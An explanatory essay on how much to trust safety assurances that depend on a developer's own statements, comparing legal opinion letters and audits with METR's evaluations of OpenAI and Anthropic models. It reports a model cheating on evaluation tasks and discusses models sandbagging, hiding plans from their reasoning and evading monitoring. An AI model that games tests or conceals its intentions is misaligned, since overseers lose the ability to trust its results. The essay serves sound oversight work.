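# How Much Weight to Give a Safety Assurance That Rests on the Developer's Own Account

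## What it means for an assurance to rest on the developer's word

An assurance is a statement that one party makes about a second party or its product for others to rely on. An auditor gives one when it reports that a company's accounts are fair, and a law firm gives one when it writes to a bank that a loan agreement binds the borrower. More recently, a few outside organisations have begun to give assurances about AI. They test a developer's newest model, often before its release, and publish their view of what it can do and how dangerous it is. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI systems, lists evaluations of this kind going back to March 2023.

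Any assurance involves three parties. The *source* is the party under assessment, such as a client, an issuer of shares, a manufacturer or an AI developer. The *assurer* examines the source and writes the assurance. The *relying party* acts on it and may be a lender, an investor, a customer, a regulator or the public.

The relying party wants an assurer because it usually cannot examine the source itself. Often the assurer cannot either, or can examine only part of it, so it asks the source for facts and builds on the answers. The relying party then has to decide how much to believe a document that is issued under an independent name but based at least partly on the source's own account.

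### Four kinds of document

In American practice, a *legal opinion letter* is a short formal letter from a law firm. *Obtaining National Consensus on Key Opinion Practices* (Keller and Weise, 2019) explains that counsel for one side of a business deal usually delivers the letter because the other side has made it a condition of closing. *Opinions of Counsel* (FitzGibbon and Glazer, 1991) points out that the work takes the lawyer's time and the client's money, so the side giving the assurance pays for it. The letter typically concludes that the company legally exists and that the agreement binds it. A speaker quoted in Business Law Today's *Customary Practice and Diligence in Legal Opinion Letters, and Cross-Border Comparisons* described the German version as a reasoned analysis that often reaches no conclusion.

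An *audit report* gives an outside accountant's view on whether a company's financial statements are fair, and an *attestation report* does the same for some other claim, such as one about security controls. Investors, lenders and regulators ask for these reports, and the audited company normally pays for them. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call for audits of the leading AI developers that cover whole organisations as well as single models. They also call for urgent work on how to pay auditors so that they depend less on the companies they audit.

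A *certificate* is a certifier's statement that a product, or a way of running an organisation, meets a named standard. Customers or regulators demand it, and the manufacturer applies and pays for it. It covers only that standard and the samples or sites the certifier examined, which may be less than a buyer imagines. Lawyers also use the word for a document in which a company's own officers state facts at the closing of a deal. An officer's certificate is evidence that an assurance can draw on.

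The developer usually requests a *third-party AI evaluation*. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how the company invites outside experts to test its models. It offers all of them payment, which never depends on the results, and some decline. METR, for example, takes no money from AI companies and is funded mostly by donations, though it uses a great deal of free model access from developers. An evaluation's conclusion is generally about capability or risk, for instance that a model could not yet automate AI research.

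"Evaluation" can refer to several kinds of outside work. The glossary to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reserves the word for a particular test and uses "assessment" for the broader judgment about whether the evidence supports a claim. METR does both. Its *Updates* include tests of new models and reviews of developers' own risk reports, such as a November 2026 review of part of an Anthropic risk report. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the developers' industry body, also has a category for experts who only lend a developer skills or staff that it lacks, which is work that isn't meant to reassure anyone. Someone who hears that outsiders "evaluated" a model should find out which of these they did.

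The four documents also differ in whom they are for. Under the American Bar Association's *Core Opinion Principles* (2017), only the addressee of an opinion letter and anyone else the letter expressly authorises may rely on it. An AI evaluation is published online for everyone. METR (2026) warned readers not to treat its evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR added that OpenAI's review had not changed the evaluation's conclusions or tone.

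### If the facts are as the source described them

These documents look different, but they all take the form "if the facts are as the source described them, then X". Opinion letters make this explicit. The lawyer sets out the investigation and the assumptions, then introduces the conclusions with the phrase "Based on the foregoing, it is our opinion that", as FitzGibbon and Glazer show. An auditor's conclusion holds if management has not hidden a second set of books that the audit failed to find. A certifier's conclusion holds if the factory goes on making the product the way it made the samples. In November 2025, METR judged another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, to be low-risk partly because of statements from OpenAI that METR had not verified and assumed to be true.

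In a hypothetical case, a developer is about to release a model. An evaluator has access only through an interface, where it can send the model tasks and read its answers and its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers. Over three weeks, the evaluator sets the model 200 tasks that a dangerous system could manage, such as breaking into a test network. The model fails nearly all the hard ones, and its reasoning contains no hint that it is holding back. The developer has stated in writing that it never rewarded or punished the model for the content of its reasoning. The evaluator concludes that the model is safe to release, provided that the developer trained it as described.

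The evaluator did some of this work itself. It chose the tasks, ran them, read the reasoning, and drew a conclusion about safety. Another evaluator with the same access could repeat the tests and dispute the conclusion.

The statement about training, by contrast, is a *representation*, a statement of fact that the source makes to the assurer. The evaluator's use of it as a premise, without establishing it independently, is *reliance*. *Verification* would have meant getting evidence for it that does not depend on the developer's word, say by inspecting the training code and logs, though the evaluator would still want some reason to think these were the real logs. Brundage and colleagues define verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true. The narrower sense used here excludes confirming it by asking the source again.

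Someone can assess a statement without either accepting it unquestioningly or verifying it. Maryellen Coggins, a former chair of the Actuarial Standards Board, explains that an actuary's reliance on other people's data "is not intended to be passive" and that the actuary is supposed to consider whether the data are reasonable and suit the purpose. This check is useful, but the actuary is still relying on the people who supplied the data, since a false statement can be reasonable.

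The training statement is also a *load-bearing premise*, meaning that the conclusion would change if the statement were false. Suppose the developer did punish the model whenever it wrote down a plan to cheat. The model may then have learned to leave such plans out of its reasoning while still acting on them. The evaluator would see clean reasoning whether the model was harmless or deceptive. The failures on the hard tasks would also be much weaker evidence, because the model might have failed on purpose without revealing it. The developer will also have told the evaluator things that could be wrong without affecting the conclusion, such as the planned release date.

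If the developer's statement about training is false, the evaluator's claim may still be correct, because the evaluator claimed only that the model is safe *if* the developer trained it as described. But the relying party wanted to know whether the model is safe, and it now has very little evidence about that. Good work by the evaluator cannot fix this, because none of that work checked whether the developer's statement was true.

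An assurance may depend on assumptions it doesn't state. Under the Core Opinion Principles, American lawyers ordinarily need not state assumptions of general application, such as that signatures are genuine and copies match the originals. The evaluator in the invented case similarly assumed, without saying so, that the model behind the interface was the one the developer meant to release.

An assurance can also rest entirely on the source's statement. The same principles bar a lawyer from basing an opinion on a representation that amounts to the legal conclusion itself. Likewise, an evaluator who called a model safe because the developer had called it safe would add only their own name to the developer's claim.

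Most real cases are mixed, and an assurance can come to depend less on the assurer's tests and more on the source's facts while the work is under way. METR set out to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's *time horizon*, the length of task (by how long it takes a human) at which the model succeeds half the time. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same software setup. The estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating as failure, more than 270 hours if it counted the cheating as success, and 71 hours if it excluded those attempts, with a confidence interval of 13 to 11,400 hours.

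METR did not consider any of these numbers robust. It still concluded, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion may well be right, but it depended far more on OpenAI's scores than it would have if METR's own measurement had worked.

### Lies, mistakes and statements that expire

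The developer's statement about training could be a lie. It could also be an honest mistake. For example, one team might have bought training data in which graders had already marked down suspicious-looking reasoning, and nobody told the person who filled in the evaluator's questionnaire. Or the statement could be true when it was made but false a month later because the developer had trained the model again.

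The relying party is equally badly off whether the developer is mistaken, lies or later changes what it does, but the remedies differ. Asking a second engineer or comparing the answer with the developer's technical papers will catch many honest mistakes, but a competent liar will have prepared for both checks. To catch a lie, the assurer needs evidence that the developer doesn't control. Brundage and colleagues accept that this is expensive, and they treat enough confidence to rule out deception, as well as error, as the goal of the most demanding audits. Even then, an audit can't show what the developer will do after it ends.

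American deal lawyers address the last problem by having the company confirm at the closing that the facts it stated earlier are still true. The opinion letter covers only the position on its date, and the law firm doesn't have to update it. This suits a transaction that closes the same day, since the lender mainly needs to know that the agreement was valid when it paid out the money.

An assurance about an AI model can go out of date because developers keep changing the model and the software around it after people have started to depend on it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit conclusion can become misleading in some respects "within days or weeks". They want findings to state explicitly the conditions under which they are valid, and to lapse automatically when those conditions fail. Without something like that, anyone relying on a six-month-old evaluation has to establish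 for themselves that the model has not changed.

### Why assurers rely at all

One reason assurers don't check everything is cost. FitzGibbon and Glazer observe that lawyers do not read every statute and regulation before giving an opinion that a deal breaks no applicable law. They look at the ones they recognise as likely to matter, and recipients accept this limited assurance because a full search would cost more than it was worth to them. Similarly, verifying every factual statement would make an assurance too expensive for most recipients, and it might arrive after the decision.

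Secrecy is another reason. To protect training data and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the Frontier Model Forum recommends giving outside assessors only the minimum information necessary. The Forum's members are the developers, who have an interest in how much counts as necessary. Still, the concern is real, and METR also considers it very reasonable for developers to check reports for leaks of intellectual property.

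Some facts about a model are, in practice, known only to its developer. For example, a model's answers do not reveal how it was trained. METR raised a hard example in its work on GPT-5.6 Sol. If future models show less misbehaviour, that might be because they behave better or because they have learned to evade the developer's monitoring. METR considers it impossible to tell which through ordinary testing before release, without deep access to the developer's internal systems.

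Finally, some statements concern the future or somebody's intentions, so there is nothing yet to inspect. A developer may state that a human will always review what the model does to its security systems. An evaluator can check that a reviewer exists today, but not that there will still be one next year. METR's low-risk finding for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max covered the next six months, on the condition that no major breakthrough occurred, and no amount of access would have let METR confirm that condition in advance. For such statements, a relying party can at most get a promise that carries serious consequences for the developer if it breaks it.

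A less comfortable reason for an assurer to accept a developer's word is that it may need the developer's goodwill. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR examined the internal use of AI at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies had no right to approve the public report, which was an improvement on earlier arrangements. But METR disclosed that, because it needed good working relationships, it let companies drop out silently and set a relatively high bar for contesting their redactions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for its candour. The same need could easily affect how hard an assurer presses a developer to prove its claims, and most assurers do not disclose such influence.

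Nearly all assurances rest partly on the source's word, so this alone does not discredit one. Its weight depends on which statements the assurer took on trust and how much the conclusion relies on them. The holder of the document first lists what the assurer accepted without checking, then judges whether the assurer was entitled to accept it. Next, the holder assesses the quality of the checking that was done, for which auditors have standard levels of assurance. The holder then asks who answers for a false statement, because a source with something to lose has more reason to be careful. The holder calculates how far the assurance should change a belief only after these steps. If that is not far enough, the remaining step is to ask for a better assurance. Anyone about to write or commission an assurance can save time by starting with that last step.

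## Listing what the assurer was told and did not check

Assurers rarely list everything they took on trust in one place. Some of it appears under a heading such as "assumptions", some is in footnotes, and some is left out because professional readers are expected to know it. So the reader should make their own list. A four-column table is enough, showing each premise, its source, whether the assurer checked it, and whether the conclusion depends on it.

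The first step is to copy out the conclusion exactly, with its limits, because a premise can be vital to one conclusion and irrelevant to another. The next is to go through the whole document, including the appendices, and list every fact the conclusion needs. Phrases like "shared with us", "we understand that" and "management represents" usually mark a fact that came from the source. A premise counts as checked only if the assurer had evidence that did not depend on the source's word, and the list should note what that evidence was. The conclusion depends on a premise if a sensible person who thought the premise was false would no longer draw that conclusion.

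Supposing the premises false one at a time works badly when several support the same point, because each looks unnecessary while the others are assumed true. If they all came from the same source, they could easily be wrong together, so it is better to suppose them all false at once.

### A worked example: GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

METR's November 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a useful example because METR itself listed much of what it was told and did not check. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk improvement on GPT-5, and that another six months of development would also pose low risk if trends held. It considered two risks, AI that speeds up AI researchers more than tenfold and "rogue replication", in which an AI system acquires and defends the resources to run independently of humans. It did not assess misuse, weapons or whether the model's goals were benign.

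For the core measurement in the report, METR gave the model software tasks and compared its success rate with the time each task takes a human, mostly using records of contractors who had done the work. From a curve fitted to the results, METR estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 75 to 350 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5. METR had marked 14 runs as failures because the model cheated. When it counted successful cheating as success and dropped seven faulty tasks, the estimate rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, which METR still considered far from concerning. On two projects that would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours, the model and an earlier version of it failed all five attempts at each.

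METR's tests could have understated what the model can do, because the model might have failed on purpose or OpenAI might have had a better way of running it. So METR sent OpenAI its assurance checklist, a set of questions about the model and the company, and published a table that pairs five of METR's assumptions with summaries of OpenAI's assertions. METR states that it did not independently verify the assertions and assumed they were true.

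The table below lists those assertions separately, along with premises from elsewhere in the report. The judgments in the last column are about METR's conclusion on the two dangers.

| Premise | Where it came from | Checked? | Load-bearing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model has a time horizon of about 2h42m | METR's tests | Yes, by measurement | Yes |
| OpenAI did not artificially suppress relevant capabilities | OpenAI | No | Yes |
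| OpenAI put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning | OpenAI | No, though METR examined 81 transcripts | Yes |
| The measured capabilities fit the trend in training compute | OpenAI | Partly, against METR's own trend | Yes |
| The reasoning is no harder to monitor than METR would assume | OpenAI, speaking of GPT-5 | No | Yes |
| OpenAI knows of no evidence that directly contradicts the core results | OpenAI | No | Yes |
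| OpenAI shared all techniques and tools known to improve performance drastically | OpenAI | Partly, by trying two alternatives | Yes |
| OpenAI does not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work | OpenAI | No | Indirectly |
| The model does no security-critical work without some human oversight | OpenAI | No | Indirectly |
| The assumptions behind the six-month forecast are reasonable | METR, with confidential information from OpenAI | Readers cannot tell | Yes |
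| The version tested was the final one | OpenAI | METR describes no check | Yes |
| No major breakthrough happens within six months | METR's own condition | Nobody could check it | Yes |

OpenAI's statements about training support the finding that the model was not *sandbagging* (deliberately doing worse on a test than it could). If OpenAI had suppressed a capability, the time horizon would describe only the suppressed model, and anyone who undid the suppression would have a more capable model. If OpenAI had punished the model for revealing bad intentions in its reasoning, the clean transcripts would be very weak evidence. OpenAI's denial of "direct" pressure on the reasoning could be true even if it had trained heavily on the final answers and the model had learned habits of concealment there that spread to its reasoning.

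The claim about training compute (roughly, the computing power used to train the model) is a cross-check on the same finding, because a model that sandbags, or fails on purpose, should score below what its training predicts. METR gives this argument more weight than the transcripts and has some support of its own for it, since the model's score fell within the range that past models suggested. METR also cites other benchmark scores, but OpenAI supplied some of those, and OpenAI knows far better than any outsider how much compute it used. If the model had received much more compute than its scores suggest, sandbagging would become a serious possibility.

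The assertion about monitoring, as printed, concerns GPT-5's reasoning, but METR needed to know about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. This may be only a slip, or shorthand for the model family. A holder who copies the premises word for word will notice the mismatch and should ask which model was meant, especially since METR found limited evidence that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reasoning contained less of the strange language it had seen in GPT-5's.

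METR's claim that it had not "drastically" underestimated the model depends on OpenAI having shared its best *elicitation* methods, the techniques for getting the most out of a model. If OpenAI held some back, its own staff could be getting far more research help from the model than METR measured, and faster AI research inside the company was one of the dangers under assessment. METR tried two other *scaffolds*, the software that lets a model run commands and keep track of a long task, and both seemed to do worse than its own. That doesn't rule out a better scaffold that nobody mentioned to METR. The word "drastically" leaves room for a tool that improves the model by half, though the conclusion could still hold if one existed.

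OpenAI asserted only that the model had no access to security-critical systems "without some human oversight", which might mean anything from approval of each action to an occasional look at a log. This assertion and the one about safety and evaluation work support a narrow claim, that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to tamper with evidence, safety or security at OpenAI. They matter to the main conclusion mostly because they affect how far the other premises can be trusted. If the model had been running OpenAI's evaluations, OpenAI's answers could be wrong without anyone there knowing. Someone worried about sabotage itself would consider both assertions essential, but METR left most of that subject out of its report.

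For the forecast, METR assumed that OpenAI might have had similar models in internal use 60 days before the release. From that assumption, METR extrapolated a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026, and it settled on 20 hours as a conservative upper bound. METR chose the 60-day figure before OpenAI had told it anything, and says that confidential information later made it more confident. In the matching table entry, it says only that OpenAI shared confidential information. The missing detail could matter because time horizons double every four months at the faster of the two trends METR cites. A head start of six months instead of 60 days would roughly double the worst case, to nearly 27 hours. METR's argument that a model below 20 hours is not dangerous would then no longer cover the model, though that would not make the model dangerous.

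The last two premises come from outside METR's table of assertions. OpenAI provided one version of the model on 4 November and another on 7 November, and said on 11 November that the second was final. The next day it warned that a bug might have affected the results and said that METR should ideally rerun its tests. METR says its results date from after the warning except where it clearly refers to an early version. According to its timeline, METR received answers to "the most critical portions" of the checklist on 10 November, but it does not say which questions those portions left out. If a holder can find out that the source left a relevant question unanswered, that question belongs in the table too, with "no answer" as its origin.

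### How lawyers and auditors disclose reliance

Lawyers have a much older convention for disclosing reliance, but it gives a less complete list. An American opinion letter usually has a paragraph in which the firm says it relied on certificates from company officers and public officials for matters of fact, without further investigation. The list of assumptions that follows looks exhaustive but usually isn't.

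The *Statement of Opinion Practices*, guidance from a joint committee of American opinion lawyers, lets a law firm leave many assumptions and limits out of its opinion letter. The Michigan Ad Hoc Committee on Legal Opinions (2018) recommended approving it. A firm can ordinarily assume, without saying so, that signatures are genuine, that copies match the originals, that the documents it reviewed are accurate and complete, and that the agreement binds the other parties. Stating one such assumption does not imply that there are no others. Every letter is also subject to a *bankruptcy exception*, for the effect of insolvency law on the agreement, and an *equitable principles limitation*, for a court's power to refuse enforcement on grounds of fairness, even if the letter mentions neither. A letter covers tax, securities or local law only if it expressly says so.

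Under the Statement, the firm may presume that the recipient knows these customs or has taken advice about them. A bank's lawyer who reads that an agreement is "enforceable" knows the exceptions. An employee or a journalist who reads the same letter will probably think that a court would enforce the agreement, because the letter doesn't list the exceptions. Lawyers can tolerate this because the letter was never meant for outsiders. An AI evaluator that publishes for everyone has to write out even the routine assumptions, because its readers include outsiders and there is no settled custom from which they could infer what was left out.

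Outsiders may also misread the assumptions that a firm does state. The Statement bars lawyers from resting an opinion on an unstated assumption they know is wrong. This rule does not cover stated assumptions, because stating them puts the recipient on notice. Lawyers still must not give an opinion that they recognise will mislead, but stating an assumption does not show that the firm believes it. If an assumption looks oddly specific, the reader should ask why it is there.

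Audit reports mostly state who is responsible for what instead of listing facts. The auditor identifies the company, the financial statements and the period, and writes that management is responsible for the statements and that the auditor is responsible for giving an opinion after an audit that tests a selection of the evidence. Management also signs a letter to the auditor confirming various facts, such as that it has disclosed any fraud it knows about, but investors normally don't see it. They can tell from the report that the auditor relied on management, but not for which facts.

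Attestation reports on security controls can be more informative about scope. In a SOC 2 report, a common type, the accountant examines the design of the controls on a single date (Type I) and may also test how well they worked over a period (Type II). METR (2026) mentions a Type I certification when describing how it protects confidential information. A reader who knows the terms can tell that this certification does not cover how well the controls worked after that date.

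### When leaving out the basis makes an opinion misleading

If an assurer does not say how it reached its opinion, readers will guess how it did. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Omnicare, Inc. v. Laborers District Council Construction Industry Pension Fund* (2015) addresses when the writer of an opinion is responsible for a wrong guess.

Omnicare provided pharmacy services to nursing-home residents. In the registration statement for a public share offering, it wrote that it believed its contracts with drug suppliers complied with the law. The federal government later sued it over alleged kickbacks from drug manufacturers, and pension funds that had bought the shares sued it under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933. That section makes an issuer liable if its registration statement contains an untrue statement of material fact or omits a material fact needed to keep the document from misleading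 readers. Buyers do not have to prove intent to deceive, and the funds did not accuse Omnicare of lying.

The U.S. Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not an untrue statement of fact just because it turns out to be wrong. An executive who writes that she believes her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market has told the truth if she believes it, though any supporting fact she adds must also be true. A sincere opinion can still mislead if the issuer omits material facts about its inquiry or knowledge, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would take from the statement, read fairly and in context. For example, "We believe our conduct is lawful" suggests that the issuer made a proper legal inquiry. If it never consulted a lawyer, or its lawyers had advised the opposite, the statement could mislead even if the issuer believed it.

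Under the Court's test, if six senior lawyers approved a practice and one junior lawyer had doubts, an issuer that keeps quiet about those doubts has not misled anyone, even if the junior lawyer was right. Whether an opinion is misleading also depends on hedges and disclaimers elsewhere in the document and on the customs of the industry. An investor who sues has to identify a particular missing fact, and the issuer's failure to reveal its basis is not enough. One candidate in this case was an Omnicare attorney's alleged warning that one contract carried a heightened legal risk. The Court sent the case back without deciding whether Omnicare had misled anybody. It said issuers can avoid liability for omissions by disclosing the basis of an opinion or making clear how tentative it is.

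Justice Scalia disagreed about omissions. He argued that people who rely on an expert also rely on the expert's judgment of how much investigation is enough, so an expert's opinion implies only that the expert thought the inquiry adequate. He predicted that when opinions turned out wrong, investors would claim that the investigation had been inadequate. That may be a fair worry about lawsuits, but his argument is less persuasive as advice to readers, because how much checking is enough depends on what the reader is about to do. Three weeks of tests might satisfy an evaluator who has a small trial release in mind, but not a government deciding whether to let the model run a power grid.

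Section 11 applies to registration statements, so *Omnicare* does not govern AI evaluations. But the Court noted that the common law of misrepresentation often treats opinions in a similar way, especially when the speaker has special knowledge that the listener lacks. *Omnicare* also provides a good test for anyone drafting an assurance. Suppose METR had written only that it thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was unlikely to be sandbagging. Many readers would have assumed that METR had looked into the model's training, when on that point it had only OpenAI's word. METR prevented this misunderstanding by publishing its table. *Omnicare* would probably have required less than the full table, but a relying party needs more than the legal minimum because it has to weigh the opinion as well as avoid being deceived by it.

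### What the source could keep out of the document

The holder also needs to know what the source could stop the assurer from writing. The GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report opens with a note on independence, similar to the one in the later GPT-5.6 Sol report. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the text. They had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check only for confidential material, but OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusions based on the checklist. METR was free to publish anything that depended only on access that had since become public, which probably includes the time horizon.

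Anthropic had an even broader right over METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). It could redact sensitive information, though METR could disclose that it had done so, and it could veto publication altogether. It redacted nothing. Anthropic also let METR say publicly, throughout the process, that a review was under way. This is a real safeguard, because outsiders who know that a review exists will notice if it fails to appear. A developer with a secret veto can release only the good reviews, so that the published reviews look better than the full set. In future, METR wants developers to review only for redactions, without a general veto.

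The same review has two other features worth copying. METR lists its public and non-public evidence separately, and says it saw only summaries of some conversations in which Anthropic followed up on staff members' survey answers. METR also discloses an unusual assumption. It expected Anthropic to correct its own report, so it published an updated review with one significant and one minor criticism removed. Readers of that version should check whether Anthropic made the corrections. In its review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) similarly identified the two versions it had assessed, dated 11 February and 3 March, and said it had seen an unredacted copy.

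Redactions can remove the information a premise table needs. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes the assurance checklist as new with GPT-5 and reports that OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. Lucas Sato, who works at METR, said in an online comment that the redactions from the published GPT-5 report included the specific language of the checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. Sato said that none of this affected the conclusions or tone, and there is no particular reason to doubt that. But readers can't properly judge OpenAI's answers without seeing the exact questions, because "Did you train on the reasoning?" and "Did you train directly on the reasoning?" may have different true answers.

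An assurer's internal rules can have a similar effect. METR tells its staff to use only public information when commenting on developers. It also warns them not to confirm that they do *not* have access to something, because ruling things out also reveals information. These rules are a sensible way to protect secrets, but they mean a reader should infer nothing from an employee's silence about a developer.

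The number of developer statements to list also depends on the developer's involvement. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* labels each past evaluation "Partnership" or "No company involvement". METR's June 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek and Qwen models is labelled "No company involvement". A report on such an evaluation should contain few or no private assurances from the developer, but the evaluator will also have had less access.

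### Signs of poor disclosure

Most of the warning signs take no technical knowledge to spot:

- The assurer says that it relied on "information provided by the company" and never lists the information. Whatever such a sentence does for the assurer in court, it leaves the reader unable to tell whether the company supplied a date or the whole argument.
- The verbs hide who did what. "We confirmed that no such training took place" could mean that an engineer read the training logs or that a manager answered an email.
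- The assurer mentions the source's answers without setting them out. In its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR lists updated questionnaire answers among the things OpenAI provided, but does not present them in a table as it had the previous November.
- The source's statements contain words such as "direct", "known" or "material", and the assurer does not explain what they exclude.
- Part of the evidence is confidential, and the assurer does not say what it was about or which conclusion depends on it.
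- Every answer is reassuring. Few companies can give a comforting reply to twenty hard questions, so the holder should ask how many questions the assurer put and whether the source declined any.
- The assurer does not identify the exact version it examined, or say who had the right to edit or block the text.
- The only available account of the conclusion is in the source's own announcement, without the conditions. The holder should ask for the original, and until it arrives should treat the quotation as a claim by the source.

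## Judging whether the assurer was entitled to rely on it

The finished table will probably have several rows in which the conclusion depends on a statement that nobody checked. The assurer may have been right to accept some of these statements, while a careful professional would have refused others or asked more about them. American lawyers and regulators have written rules about the difference, which come down to four questions that a reader can ask about any assurance:

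1. Was the person who made the statement in a position to know?
2. Was it a fact, or was it the assurer's conclusion in other words?
3. Did the assurer know, or have reason to suspect, that it was wrong?
4. Could the assurer easily have checked it?

Good answers show only that the assurer used some judgment in accepting the statement. They don't make it true, since a law firm can follow every rule and still pass on a client's lie. If the answers are bad, the holder should treat the premise as a bare claim by the source, no matter whose name is on the document.

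### A fact, from someone who knows it

The rules for American opinion letters let lawyers rely on facts from other people, including the client, because lawyers typically don't know all the facts an opinion needs. Under the Statement of Opinion Practices, in the 2018 text that the Michigan Ad Hoc Committee on Legal Opinions circulated, the information must come from "an appropriate source". Lawyers may not rely on it if they know it is wrong, or know of facts that they recognise make it unreliable. The American Bar Association's 2017 draft of the Core Opinion Principles mentioned an inappropriate source only as an example of what makes information unreliable, alongside information that is "irregular on its face". The 2018 text made an appropriate source part of the rule.

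The rule doesn't define "appropriate", but the idea is that the person making the statement should be in a position to know. The officer who keeps a company's minutes can say whether the board approved a loan, and the head of sales probably can't. At an AI developer, the engineer who set up a model's training can say whether the model's reasoning affected its rewards, but a policy employee who fills in the evaluator's questionnaire can only repeat what someone else said. Evaluators usually attribute statements to the company, which hides this difference, so the holder should ask who answered and how they knew.

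A lawyer may not rely on a client's statement of the legal conclusion itself. However, the Statement allows a lawyer to rely on a legal conclusion in a certificate from an appropriate government official, who has authority over the matter and normally has no stake in the deal. So an assurer can sometimes rely on someone else's conclusion, but not on that of the party it is assessing.

Lawyers can also get around the rule by assuming the conclusion. The staff of the U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission look for this when a company sells shares to the public, because the company must file a lawyer's opinion that the shares are legally issued. In Staff Legal Bulletin No. 19, *Legality and Tax Opinions in Registered Offerings* (2011), the staff object to assumptions that are too broad or that "assume away" the issue. A lawyer may not assume that the company legally exists, has enough authorised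 shares, or has taken every corporate step needed to issue them. These points make up most of what "legally issued" means, so assuming them would leave the lawyer almost nothing to decide.

The staff apply the same reasoning to tax opinions. If the tax on an investment depends on whether the business is a partnership, the lawyer can't begin with "Assuming the registrant is a partnership" and then describe how the law taxes partnerships. The bulletin gives only the staff's views and does not have the force of a rule, but readers can use its reasoning as a quick test outside securities law, by comparing the assumption with the conclusion and asking what work the assurer did to get from one to the other.

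The staff say in the bulletin that lawyers should not assume the material facts underlying an opinion, yet they let lawyers assume that what company officers say about questions of fact is correct. The most likely reason for the difference is that an officer is supposed to know the facts and can be blamed for a false statement, whereas nobody has claimed that a bare assumption is true. An AI evaluator who writes "we assume the developer did not train on the reasoning" therefore gives the reader less to rely on than one who writes that a named head of training said so.

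### What the assurer had reason to suspect

Under the Statement of Opinion Practices, information counts against lawyers only if they actually knew it and saw why it mattered. A lawyer who fails to notice a *red flag* in the file (information that should make a competent assurer doubt a statement) has not broken this rule.

The U.S. Treasury holds tax advisers to a stricter standard in its rule on written advice (31 CFR 10.37, in the online Code of Federal Regulations under *Duties and Restrictions Relating to Practice Before the Internal Revenue Service*). An adviser must make reasonable efforts to find out the relevant facts and may not rely on anyone's representations if doing so would be unreasonable, as it is when the adviser "knows or reasonably should know" that a representation, or an assumption behind it, is incorrect, incomplete or inconsistent. The adviser also may not take into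 account the chance that the return won't be audited.

Even so, a companion Treasury rule on tax returns generally lets an adviser rely in good faith on a client's information without verifying it. But the adviser must ask further questions if the information looks wrong or incomplete, or conflicts with another important fact.

A holder should use the Treasury's standard, because the holder wants to know whether the premise is true, and a red flag casts the same doubt on it whether or not the assurer noticed. The lawyers' standard is a reasonable way to decide whether a firm behaved honestly. A tax adviser in METR's place, for example, would have had to ask why OpenAI's answer about monitoring GPT-5.1-Codex-Max named GPT-5. METR may well have asked, but it didn't publish an answer.

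A Massachusetts trial court decided *Dean Foods v. Pappathanasi* in December 2004. The case involved a law firm that had the red flag in its own office. In June 1998, Garelick Farms bought West Lynn Creamery. The sellers stated in the contract that West Lynn faced no lawsuits or government investigations except those on an attached schedule. Garelick also required a letter from West Lynn's law firm, Rubin and Rudman. According to FindLaw's *Liability for Attorneys' Opinion Letters*, the firm wrote that "to our knowledge" there was no pending or threatened litigation and no continuing government investigation beyond those on the schedule. It added that it had relied on the facts in the contract without investigating them, and that nothing had come to its attention to make it doubt them.

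About nine months before the closing, the same firm had begun representing West Lynn in a grand jury's criminal investigation. The lawyers working on the sale knew this and had recommended that the client disclose it, but the schedule didn't mention it. Quimbee's *Dean Foods Co. v. Pappathanasi* describes how, twelve days before the closing, Gene Barton, the partner supervising the letter, asked another partner, Michael Altman, how the investigation stood. Altman replied that he believed it had ended. He had little basis for this. According to a footnote in FindLaw's account, he had heard nothing from the prosecutor for six months and "guesstimated" that the matter had probably gone away. Altman also didn't know that Barton would use his answer to support the letter.

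The investigation had not ended. West Lynn pleaded guilty in 2001, paid a fine of $7.2 million and spent about $2.17 million on lawyers. The buyer sued the law firm, and the court held the firm liable for more than $9 million in damages and costs.

The court regarded the sentence about investigations as more a statement of fact than an opinion, and held that the firm had to make whatever inquiry was customary before writing it. To determine what was customary, the court used expert witnesses, a bar committee's report on opinion letters and the firm's own policy. The policy required a second partner to review the letter and its supporting material. A second partner approved the letter, but nobody had told him about the grand jury. The court also suggested that the firm could have learned the state of the investigation by asking a lawyer for someone else involved in it.

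Two Boston lawyers writing on FindLaw were troubled that the court had counted the knowledge of every lawyer in the firm. TriBar, a committee of bar groups that writes the leading guidance on opinion letters, had said that a "no litigation" statement reflects only what the lawyers preparing the letter know. TriBar considered it impractical to ask everyone in a large firm. The 2018 Statement similarly says that lawyers need not ask around the firm or search its records unless they recognise that a particular colleague or file is likely to have information they need.

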